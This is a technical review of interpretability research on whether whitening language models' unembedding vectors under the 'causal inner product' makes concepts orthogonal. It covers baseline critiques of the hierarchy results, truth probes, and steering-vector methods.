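**Regularization.** LLaMA-2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so Cov(γ) generally has an inverse without any added constant. The context-specific matrix Cov[γ | λ] often has no inverse, because a confident prediction gives weight to only a few tokens. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a constant to its eigenvalues. Adding a constant τ to the eigenvalues of Cov(γ) limits the influence of tiny eigenvalues but loses exact invariance, since A(Cov(γ) + τI)Aᵀ equals A Cov(γ) Aᵀ + τI only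 if A is orthogonal.

The size of the constant τ can determine whether any whitening takes place. Acharya and colleagues use τ = 0.1 by default. Shravan measured an average squared length of about 0.94 for the unembedding vectors of Llama-3.2-1B. The 2,048 eigenvalues of the uncentered matrix add up to this number, so they average about 0.0005. If the vectors are not rescaled first, adding 0.1 to each eigenvalue makes most of them nearly equal and leaves the largest at most about ten times the smallest, so the resulting inner product is close to the ordinary dot product. The condition number of 14,000 that Acharya and colleagues report for this model must come from a much smaller constant. Expressing τ as a fraction of the average eigenvalue would make results easier to compare between models.

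**Tied embeddings.** In a tied model, the unembedding vectors are also the input vectors, so changing γ to Aγ + β changes what the first layer receives. To keep the predictions the same, an extra step must undo this change after the input lookup. The algebra of the inner product still holds, but its interpretation is less clear, because some of the variance in the embedding matrix may help distinguish input tokens rather than predict output tokens. For tied models, the input-embedding row of the table above isn't an independent check.

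Park and colleagues found that the ordinary dot product separates concepts fairly well in LLaMA-2 but poorly in Gemma-2B. They suggest that tying the embedding and unembedding matrices gives Gemma's vectors a meaningful origin. Differences between vectors don't depend on the origin, so this can't be the direct cause. Gemma-2B more likely has a more uneven covariance matrix, which would distort raw cosines between differences wherever the origin lies.

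## Controlled tests of orthogonality under the causal inner product

According to the derivation, concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. This is hard to test because in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two whitened vectors are nearly at right angles. A cosine near 0 between male⇒female and English⇒French means little without a comparison to the cosines between meaningless directions. The first tests lacked this comparison, which later tests added after critics objected.

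### Heatmaps of 27 concepts

Park and colleagues first checked whether each of their 27 concepts has a direction. They left out one of a concept's word pairs at a time, averaged the differences between the two words' unembedding vectors across the remaining pairs, and measured how far the left-out pair's difference extended along that average. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. For every concept except thing⇒part (for example, "bus" and "seats"), the concept's own pairs aligned with its direction much better than random pairs did.

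Park and colleagues then plotted the absolute whitened cosine between each pair of concepts in LLaMA-2-7B as a heatmap. Most of the 351 values were close to 0. The larger ones formed blocks, mainly among the ten concepts about verbs and the four about languages. They read these blocks as groups of related meanings.

Much of the block structure could arise even if the concepts had no related meanings. Six of the verb concepts are the six possible contrasts between four verb forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". Suppose every word had a random vector, orthogonal to all the others and equal in length. The differences "adds" − "add" and "adding" − "add" would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "add", while "adds" − "add" and "added" − "adding" would have a cosine of 0. The same applies to the language concepts. English⇒French and French⇒German would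 have an absolute cosine of 0.5 if their lists used the same French words, while English⇒French and German⇒Spanish would have a cosine of 0. Park and colleagues report this pattern for LLaMA-2, where English⇒French has a high inner product with the two concepts that start from French and almost none with German⇒Spanish.

The capitalization result is more informative. The direction for lower⇒upper, as in "always" and "Always", has a clearly nonzero inner product with every language concept except French⇒Spanish. French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, but German capitalizes all nouns, so a pair like "ami" and "Freund" changes the case as well as the language. Shared words probably don't explain this result. The vectors seem to have a common component for capital letters that is also present in the directions computed from the language pairs.

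Park and colleagues also made heatmaps with the ordinary dot product and were surprised that it "somewhat works" in LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were already nearly orthogonal. The main exception was frequent⇒infrequent, whose high raw cosines with many separable concepts fell sharply after whitening. This fits the evidence that rare and frequent tokens move apart during training, leaving a high-variance direction that whitening shrinks. In Gemma-2B, only the whitened cosines showed a sensible pattern. These comparisons favor whitening, although they rely on reading heatmaps by eye and include no made-up concepts.

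### The default size of a whitened cosine

How small would the cosines be if the concepts meant nothing? Let z₁, …, z_N be the centered and whitened vectors of all N tokens, so that

(1/N) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ = I

The average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens is then

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢᵀzⱼ)² = tr[((1/N) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ)²] = tr(I) = d

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of the vectors is also d. If all the vectors have the same length, dividing by d² turns the squared dot products into squared cosines, and their average is

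d / d² = 1/d

The result does not depend on the original unembedding matrix, so the average squared cosine would be 1/d whether the matrix came from a trained model or a random number generator. The typical size of a cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B (d = 2,048) and 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B (d = 4,096). Leaving out the pairs that match a token with itself lowers the LLaMA-2 figure to 0.015 and hardly changes the Gemma figure.

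The average squared cosine of a collection of vectors in d dimensions cannot be lower than 1/d. For centered vectors of equal length before whitening, it is 1/k, where k is the effective number of directions in the formula for IsoScore. Whitening raises k to its maximum, d, which makes the vocabulary as close to orthogonal, on average, as the number of dimensions allows. Real whitened vectors differ in length, so their average squared cosine is somewhat above 1/d.

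Pairing words at random and averaging the differences between their whitened vectors gives a direction for a made-up concept. This direction is equally likely to have a large component along any axis, so its cosine with another such direction, built from other words, is also typically about 1/√d. On a heatmap with colors from 0 to 1, cosines of 0.02 and 0.05 look the same.

Average orthogonality is therefore uninformative. But the calculation fixes only the average over the whole vocabulary, so individual pairs of concepts, such as capitalization and German, can still have large cosines. We can learn something about the model from which pairs do.

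*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that cosines between concepts would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to improve on this default. That standard is too strict for directions estimated from a few dozen word pairs, because the noise in two estimates typically has a cosine of about 1/√d even if the true directions are exactly orthogonal. A fairer test would compare separable concepts with inseparable ones that share no words, then repeat the comparison after shuffling the vectors among the words.

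### Categories and hierarchies

In their later paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues extended the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Adding the vector v_animal to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. It must therefore raise the logits of all animal words equally. With z(y) as the whitened unembedding vector of the word y, this means

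v_animalᵀz(y) = b for every animal word, and 0 for every other word

"Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues choose the length of the vector so that ‖v_animal‖² = b.

This leads to their main prediction, that v_animal is orthogonal to v_mammal − v_animal. The reason is easiest to see if v_mammal is simply the average of the mammal words' vectors. Every mammal is an animal, so the dot product of v_animal with this average is b, and

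v_animalᵀ(v_mammal − v_animal) = b − b = 0

The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus an orthogonal part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. The theory also predicts that plant⇒animal is orthogonal to mammal⇒bird.

To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words have a high average and low variance.

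Park and colleagues first estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and checked it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words, and the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. This is the paper's best evidence that the categories are real features of the vectors, because a direction fitted to meaningless groups doesn't carry over to new words.

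Another experiment added a direction of length 1 to the hidden state and measured the change in log odds between words.

| Direction added | Change between its own two categories | Change between two subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal⇒reptile) |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal⇒food) |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete⇒player) |

Random groups of words can produce similar numbers, so these results are weaker evidence of selective control than they appear. The average of n unrelated whitened vectors has a squared length of about d/n. In Gemma-2B, the averages of two random groups of 50 words each are therefore about √(2,048/50 + 2,048/50) ≈ 9.1 apart. Adding the direction of that difference would change the log odds between the two groups by 9.1 on average and leave the odds between unrelated groups almost unchanged. Park and colleagues average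 over all the words in each category, apparently including those used to estimate the direction. The test with held-out words avoids this problem.

The experiment also doesn't require running the model on any text. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added direction with a difference between unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every context.

### Made-up categories and random matrices

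*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenged an early version of the hierarchy paper by running that paper's code on cases where the theory should fail.

- **Made-up categories:** one group contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Five such groups, each with around 100 unrelated words, gave plots much like those for animals.
- **Emotions:** words for joy clustered around zero along the direction for sadness. The critique expected negative values, since the two are opposites.
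- **Random unembeddings:** after whitening, an untrained matrix gave the same kinds of plots for real animal categories.

A random group of words can look well separated from the rest of the vocabulary because the plot uses the same words that defined the direction. The average vector of 100 unrelated words in 2,048 dimensions has a length of about √(2,048/100) ≈ 4.5. Along its direction, those 100 words average 4.5, while the rest of the vocabulary averages about 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

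A small example shows that made-up hierarchies can satisfy the theory exactly. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Suppose also that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a alone is a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. The dot product of the "blegg" vector with the difference between the two, a − (a + b + c)/3, is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. Any other grouping would work equally well. Whitening can produce such a vocabulary whenever there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the result holds only approximately for that model.

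The critique makes a similar point about shapes. Park and colleagues represent a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, by the shape whose corners are the category vectors. Four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are extremely unlikely to lie in one plane, so they would form a tetrahedron too, and the shape is therefore no evidence of meaning. A better test would be whether held-out words gather at its corners.

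The plots are also hard to interpret. A reader of the critique commented that mammal words help define both the "animal" and "mammal" directions. They appear high on both axes because of how the axes are computed.

The example of joy and sadness is the weakest part of the objection. Park pointed out in a reply that the plot used directions for sadness and for all emotions, but not one for joy. With the critique's own word lists, the cosine between the vectors for joy and sadness was 0.22, ten times the default size of 0.022, so the two are not orthogonal. The theory predicts a positive value for two kinds of emotion, since both vectors should contain the vector for "emotion". A positive value also makes sense for prediction, because a sentence that begins "She was overcome with" makes words for both feelings more likely.

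One would steer a model from sadness to joy along the difference between their vectors, joy minus sadness. Park's figures imply that this difference has a cosine of −0.68 with the vector for sadness, so moving along it reduces sadness. Steering between opposites is therefore possible even if they are not negatively correlated, contrary to the critique's concern.

### Shuffled words and split samples

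Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added several in the second version of the paper. The version published at ICLR 2025 includes them. Some concern the cosine between a parent category's vector p and the difference c − p, where c is the vector of one of its subcategories. The theory predicts that this cosine is 0.

The table compares the results Park and colleagues describe for Gemma-2B with the values one can calculate for random, orthogonal word vectors of equal length when category vectors are plain averages.

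| Comparison | Calculated for random vectors | Result for Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, randomly chosen parent | −0.71, if c and p have equal length | far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | −0.24 or −0.16, if the subcategory has a half or a quarter of the parent's words | about −0.2 |
| Real vectors, true parent, all words | – | near 0 |
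| Real vectors, true parent, separate 70% samples | – | near 0 |

The random parents show that high dimensionality alone doesn't produce the result. If c and p are orthogonal, (c − p)ᵀp equals −‖p‖², so the cosine is strongly negative instead of 0.

Overlapping word lists do produce it, however. Suppose that the parent has n words, m of which also belong to the subcategory, and that all word vectors are orthogonal with squared length d. The average of the parent's words then satisfies pᵀp = d/n. Each of the m shared words contributes d/(mn) to cᵀp, so cᵀp is also d/n, and

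(c − p)ᵀp = d/n − d/n = 0

This explains why shuffling the vectors made no difference when Park and colleagues used all the words.

To break this link, they drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so a word in the subcategory's sample has only a 70% chance of being in the parent's. For random vectors, cᵀp stays at d/n on average, but pᵀp rises to d/(0.7n) because the parent's average uses fewer words. The cosine becomes negative, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found after shuffling. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near 0.

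This comparison addresses the claim that any set of categories would do equally well. If animal words share a component, the averages of two different samples of them will both contain it. Shuffling removes that component, so only the real vectors pass the test.

The comparison is weaker evidence for orthogonality itself. If subcategories divide up all of a parent's words, the average of their vectors, weighted by size, is exactly p. The weighted average of (c − p)ᵀp is therefore 0, whatever the vectors mean. Park and colleagues' estimator isn't a plain average, so this holds only approximately for their results. It also doesn't explain why the values for individual subcategories stay close to 0. They would if mammals, birds and fish each differ from the average animal in ways unrelated to the average itself. A model could have such vectors without any mechanism that changes "animal" while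 leaving the choice between mammals and birds unchanged.

A heatmap of similarities between categories gives further evidence of real structure. Categories close together in WordNet, such as siblings (categories with the same parent), had clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, siblings became nearly orthogonal, so their similarity depends on what the words mean. Parents and their subcategories remained similar after shuffling because they still shared words. As with the 27 concepts, the informative cosines are the ones that differ from 0.

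### Real and random eigenvectors

Shuffling words tests whether the concepts matter. Acharya and colleagues instead kept the concepts and replaced the covariance matrix with one that has the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. If the real matrix captures how a model organizes meaning, whitening with it should work better than whitening with the random one.

Their test was to carry a concept direction from one language to another. For each concept, they averaged the differences between last-layer hidden states for pairs of words, once in the source language and once in the target language. They then moved the source direction v in three steps:

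v′ = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v

Σ_source and Σ_target are matrices computed from the unembedding vectors of each language's tokens, and Q is the rotation that best aligns the two languages after whitening. A high cosine between v′ and the direction found directly in the target language counts as success. The baseline uses a rotation without whitening.

Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real matrices beat the baseline in 50.3% of comparisons. Whitening with random eigenvectors, over five random seeds, beat it in 51.0%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from evening out the variance, not from the particular directions in the matrix.

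But there was hardly any benefit to explain. A 50% win rate would be expected if whitening did nothing, and the average cosine improved by only 0.0009 with the real eigenvectors and 0.0010 with the random ones. Because both versions barely improved on the baseline, comparing them can't show which part of whitening matters.

The constant added to the eigenvalues may explain why all three methods performed alike. Acharya and colleagues added 0.1 in this test. Unless they rescaled the vectors first, this makes most of Llama-3.2-1B's eigenvalues almost equal, so whitening changes the relative scale of most directions by less than 1%, with either set of eigenvectors. A constant well below the average eigenvalue would give a more meaningful test.

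Acharya and colleagues also apply the matrix to the wrong kind of vector. Their concept directions are differences between hidden states, which should be multiplied by Σ^(1/2) under the causal inner product, not Σ^(−1/2). They therefore shrink the source direction where, according to the theory, they should stretch it. They also compute the matrix without subtracting the mean, and they judge success by the ordinary cosine between hidden-state directions, which a few extreme coordinates can dominate.

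For these reasons, the result shows only that this procedure doesn't help transfer concepts between languages. It doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Park and colleagues' theory also doesn't predict that whitening should help with transfer. If language and gender are separable, the differences "queen" − "king" and "reine" − "roi" should already be parallel within a model, so no rotation is needed.

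Using random eigenvectors as a control for the heatmaps could also mislead. Only the real covariance matrix turns the vocabulary's covariance into the identity, so only real whitening guarantees an average squared cosine near 1/d. Random eigenvectors would usually leave larger cosines, so the real matrix would give smaller ones even if the concepts were meaningless. To test orthogonality, researchers would have to change both the matrix and the concepts.

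### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

The shuffled controls show that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect real categories, but not why they do. Park and colleagues start from what a concept vector should do, such as raise the odds of all animal words equally. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* proposes a simpler explanation, that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text and that this alone produces most of the hierarchical pattern.

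The theory measures how much more often words i and j occur together than chance would predict:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

P_ij is the probability of the two words occurring together, and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. M_ij is 0 if the words occur independently. Earlier work on word2vec showed that the dot products between its word vectors approximate this matrix. In English Wikipedia, M_ij falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps t between two words in the hierarchy. The fitted curve is

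f(t) = 1.967 e^(−1.235t)

If M_ij depends only on this distance, its eigenvectors follow the branches of the tree. Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for all seven words. The second has opposite signs for plants and animals, and its eigenvalue is about 2.7 with the fitted curve. The eigenvectors that separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree" each have an eigenvalue of f(0) − f(2) ≈ 1.8. Broad distinctions therefore account for more of the variance among these words than fine ones do.

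To test this prediction, the researchers sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 top-level words. They compared the leading eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix with those computed from word2vec-style vectors and from Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Both sets matched the theory better than they did after the researchers shuffled vectors across the vocabulary or within each tree. Hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama also matched better than chance, but much less closely.

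The same theory reproduces the parent–child result. The researchers built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone, then applied Park and colleagues' estimator with separate 70% samples. The cosine between p and c − p was again far from 0 for random parents and close to 0 for true ones, though not exactly 0, even though the vectors contained no noise. The published results can therefore be explained without exact orthogonality or a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

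This success is partly because the test is easy to pass. Any vectors in which the words of a category share a component should give values near 0 on average, whether or not that component comes from co-occurrence. The match between eigenvectors is better evidence for the co-occurrence account because it depends on the order in which branches separate.

The two explanations can both be true. A language model learns to predict words from their contexts, so it has to learn which words occur together, and the resulting vectors may be useful for changing one concept without disturbing others. Researchers could test whether co-occurrence causes the pattern by training models on text in which they had changed how often related words appear together. If the unembedding vectors followed the altered statistics instead of the WordNet hierarchy, that would support the co-occurrence account.

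The hierarchical pattern in Gemma also appears without whitening, so it isn't specific evidence for the causal inner product. The heatmap comparison for Gemma-2B is still the clearest evidence that whitening itself improves the angles between concepts, but it has no shuffled control.

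## What whitening changes for probes and steering vectors

Researchers use concept directions mainly as probes and steering vectors. A probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a hidden state, such as whether a statement is true or false. To change the model's output, researchers add a steering vector to the hidden state. Whitening gives a probe no new information, but it can change which probe the training finds, how similar two directions look and how a steering vector affects the output.

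### What stays the same and what changes

A probe with weights w and constant b gives the hidden state h the score wᵀh + b and classifies it by the sign of the score. Suppose that an invertible matrix A turns every h into Ah. A probe with the weights A⁻ᵀw then gives the same scores as before:

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh

Every linear probe on the original embeddings has a counterpart on the whitened embeddings that gives the same outputs, so the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is the same before and after whitening. Centering changes only the probe's bias, b. If whitening makes a probe more accurate, the gain comes from the training method or from limited data.

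Regularization is a common reason that whitening changes what a linear probe learns. Many training methods penalize the squared length of the probe's weight vector w. If a coordinate shrinks by a factor of 10, its weight must grow by a factor of 10 to give the same scores, which makes its penalty 100 times larger. The penalty therefore favors coordinates with large values, and whitening changes that preference by giving all coordinates equal variance.

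Dropping the penalty doesn't always restore invariance. With more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors usually classify the training data perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then tends towards the one with the widest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, so it depends on the coordinates.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) analyzes a model with two features. One follows the label, plus noise of variance σ². The other is spurious, is γ times as large, and has a correlation of ρ with the label in the training data. When γ = 10, ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, a probe that uses the plain difference between the class means weights one standard deviation of the spurious feature 50 times as heavily as one of the real feature. Whitening reduces this ratio to one eighth. If γ is 0.1 instead, whitening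 makes the probe rely more on the spurious feature, because it raises the ratio from 0.005 to one eighth.

Nearest-neighbor searches have no weights to adjust, so whitening can change their results. If the covariance is diag(100, 1), the point (0, 2) is closer to the origin than (5, 0). After whitening, their distances from the origin are 2 and 0.5, so (5, 0) is closer.

Whitening also changes projections. Researchers sometimes remove a concept from a hidden state by subtracting the state's projection onto the concept's direction. Removing (1, 1) from (10, 0) this way leaves (5, −5) under the ordinary dot product. Whitening both vectors, removing the projection and then converting back leaves about (9.9, −0.1).

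### Probe weights and mean differences

The difference between two hidden states changes from v to Av when every h becomes Ah. The same is true of a steering vector and of the difference δ between the mean hidden states of two classes. Probe weights change from w to A⁻ᵀw. Unembedding vectors change in the same way as probe weights, because a logit is also a score, λᵀγ. (In the derivation of the causal inner product, A acted on the unembedding vectors, so the two rules were the other way round.)

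Adding v changes the probe's score by the dot product wᵀv, which stays the same under any invertible linear map A. The plain cosine between w and v also divides by their lengths, which A can change, so using it requires additional justification.

Linear discriminant analysis shows how far apart the two kinds of vector can be. It chooses the weights

w = S⁻¹δ

where S is the covariance of the hidden states within each class, averaged over the classes. Using the covariance of all the hidden states together gives the same direction. If both classes are normally distributed with covariance S, no other linear score separates them better.

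With S = diag(100, 1) and δ = (2, 2), the weights are w = (0.02, 2). The class means differ equally along both coordinates, but the first is much noisier, so the probe gives it almost no weight. For classes of equal size, this probe classifies 84% of examples correctly, compared with 58% using δ as the weights.

The plain cosine between w and δ is 0.71. Whitening with S turns both vectors into (0.2, 2), so their cosine becomes 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10 instead would lower the plain cosine to 0.10, although the recomputed probe would make the same predictions. A cosine of 0.71 therefore doesn't mean that the probe captures only part of the concept.

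To compare a probe with a mean difference δ, one can first multiply the probe's weights w by Σ, the covariance of all the hidden states. The result, Σw, is called the probe's activation pattern and describes how hidden states tend to vary as the probe's score rises. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that for discriminant analysis, Σw is exactly parallel to δ.

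*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) computed these vectors for 150 trained probes, on 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between the activation pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes would seem to have missed the difference between the classes if judged by their weights alone. The 0.99 cosine mostly confirms the algebra, since it shows that trained probes behave much like discriminant analysis.

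### Comparing two probes

For two probes, the covariance matrix belongs between the weights without being inverted. The product w₁ᵀΣw₂ is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

is the correlation between their scores. If Σ = diag(100, 1), probes with the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a plain cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83. They give similar answers on most inputs because the inputs vary mainly along the first coordinate.

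In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used this measure to explain when a truth probe works on a new kind of statement. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on several types of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and on two datasets of lies, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The correlation-based cosine, computed with the covariance of the test data, explained 98% of the variation in performance, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

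Much of this success follows from the definition, because probes were nearly perfect on the type of data they had trained on, and a probe whose scores closely track those of a nearly perfect probe must also separate the classes well. The calculation also needs a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict performance on a domain without labels. The comparison still shows that a low plain cosine is weak evidence that two probes detect different properties. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work that found that truth directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal by plain cosine. That finding needs rechecking with score correlations, although those probes also transferred poorly between tasks.

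### A truth probe with and without the covariance

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and computed the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models. When they tested a probe on held-out statements from the dataset used to build it, they multiplied this mean difference by the inverse covariance, which makes the probe a discriminant analysis. On other datasets, they used the mean difference alone.

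Their reason is that the correction depends on what else varies in the data. Suppose truth and some other feature each have a direction in the hidden states, and the two directions are not at right angles. A good classifier tilts its weights to cancel the other feature. If that feature varies less or not at all in a new dataset, the tilt no longer helps. The mean difference doesn't include the tilt, so it may be a better estimate of the truth direction.

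To find out which direction changes the models' answers, Marks and Tegmark had the models label statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. They added each direction to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The table shows results for the false statements, where 0 means adding the direction had no effect and 1 means the model labeled them "TRUE" as confidently as it does true statements.

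| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated versions | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

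The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not predict the effect of steering. However, the way Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions favored the mean difference. They scaled each one so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. For the mean difference, this step is δ itself. For a probe with weights w, its length is ‖δ‖ times the cosine between w and δ. With a cosine of 0.3, the probe's step would be less than a third as long. Part of the gap may therefore come from the smaller step rather than a worse direction.

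The last row is a reason for more caution. Its direction comes from nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, but it worked almost as well as a truth direction in the 13B model. In the Spanish dataset, true statements are also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95, so successful steering on that dataset can't show whether a direction represents truth or probability.

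### Which direction steers best

Sadeghi and Becker made a fairer comparison by fixing the side effects. They used a family of directions that runs from discriminant analysis to the mean difference:

w_κ ∝ (S + κI)⁻¹δ

A large κ gives the mean difference, and a small κ gives nearly full covariance correction. κ was measured relative to the average variance per coordinate. That variance was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so the same raw constant would mean almost no whitening in LLaMA and almost full whitening in Gemma. In the example with S = diag(100, 1), setting κ to the average variance of 50.5 gives a direction whose cosine with δ is 0.90.

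For each direction, they adjusted the steering strength until the model's predictions on neutral sentences changed by a fixed KL divergence. They then measured the effect on truthfulness and review sentiment. Across three models, two concepts and ten layers, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations.

The mean difference was not always the best steering direction. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% more strongly, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for both probing and steering. The results apply to discriminant directions, not to every trained probe. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse, so even the small-κ end of the family is not a true discriminant analysis.

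*WAQS* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in theory. It assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance S, derives S⁻¹δ as the steering vector, and regards the mean difference δ as correct only when S is the identity. The derivation combines a pull towards the positive class with a push away from the negative class, each weighted by the inverse covariance. Under these assumptions, a step along S⁻¹δ does raise the log odds of the positive class more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

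But this solution depends on the coordinates, because length does. S⁻¹δ changes like a probe under an invertible map, so adding it to the hidden states has different effects in two models that make identical predictions. Adding δ has the same effect in both. Under the same assumptions, adding δ also moves the whole negative class exactly onto the positive class, whereas adding S⁻¹δ = (0.02, 2) in the example barely changes the first coordinate. The experiments by Sadeghi and Becker also favor directions nearer δ.

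Using a probe as a steering vector could explain a weak result in the truthfulness study. Ying and colleagues added probe directions to the hidden states of Llama-8B and measured the log odds of correct over incorrect answers. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log odds by 0.05 on average, and a general truth direction lowered them by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may play no causal role in the model's answers. Since these directions were classifier weights, the test should be repeated with the corresponding activation patterns.

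### Moving directions between models

The same distinction applies when researchers transfer directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between different models' hidden states. They transferred mean differences with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Mean differences kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set beforehand.

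*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's and applies it to steering vectors. By the transformation rules, this is the wrong map, because steering vectors transform like hidden states. For example, if diag(1/10, 1) maps the first model's unembedding vectors to the second's, then diag(10, 1) maps its hidden states. A steering vector (1, 1) should therefore become (10, 1), but the unembedding map turns it into (0.1, 1), whose cosine similarity with the correct vector is only 0.20.

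They nevertheless transferred steering vectors successfully within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, probably because the cosines between unembedding vectors are similar across models in each family. This similarity suggests that the map is close to a rotation with uniform scaling, for which both rules give the same direction. The method is less reliable for models whose covariance spectra differ.

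### Probing and steering in the last layer

In the last layer, the causal inner product connects probe directions with steering directions. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, using concept directions γ_W computed only from word pairs.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests probing on passages of random length from French and Spanish Wikipedia, computing λᵀγ_W for the concept French⇒Spanish. Scores were mostly negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not separate the languages. This is good evidence that word pairs can yield a working probe without any training on passages, but it doesn't support whitening, because λᵀγ_W is an ordinary dot product and stays the same under every invertible map.

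The steering test does use the covariance. Park and colleagues converted the word direction into a hidden-state direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, and added it with strength α to contexts where the next word should be "king". The table lists the five most probable next tokens after "Long live the" when they steered from male to female.

| Strength α | Most probable tokens, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen, _ |
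| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King, _ |
| 0.2 | queen, Queen, _, lady, king |
| 0.3 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |

Steering raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king". As in the steering test on categories, these changes follow from the word vectors alone, so the second result only repeats the finding that gender and capitalization are nearly orthogonal after whitening. The ranking provides further evidence because it also depends on the context and all the other tokens. Steering with γ_W itself, scaled to produce an equal side effect, would show how much of the success comes from the inverse covariance.

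In their later paper on the geometry of the softmax, Park and colleagues criticize this kind of test, because fixed log odds between two words don't prevent probability from moving to unrelated words. They also describe adding a probe vector to a hidden state as a type mismatch. Their alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps Δλ that satisfy

Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

where β is the probe, ε is a small number and Cov[γ | λ] is the context-specific covariance. The correction therefore adapts to the words that are plausible in the context.

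One example context ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to change the next verb to its third-person form. In Gemma-3-4B, adding the probe directly moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across a range of concepts, dual steering preserved the other aspects of the prediction better on all three measures. One of these was a KL divergence closely related to the one dual steering minimizes, so part of that advantage follows from what the method optimizes.

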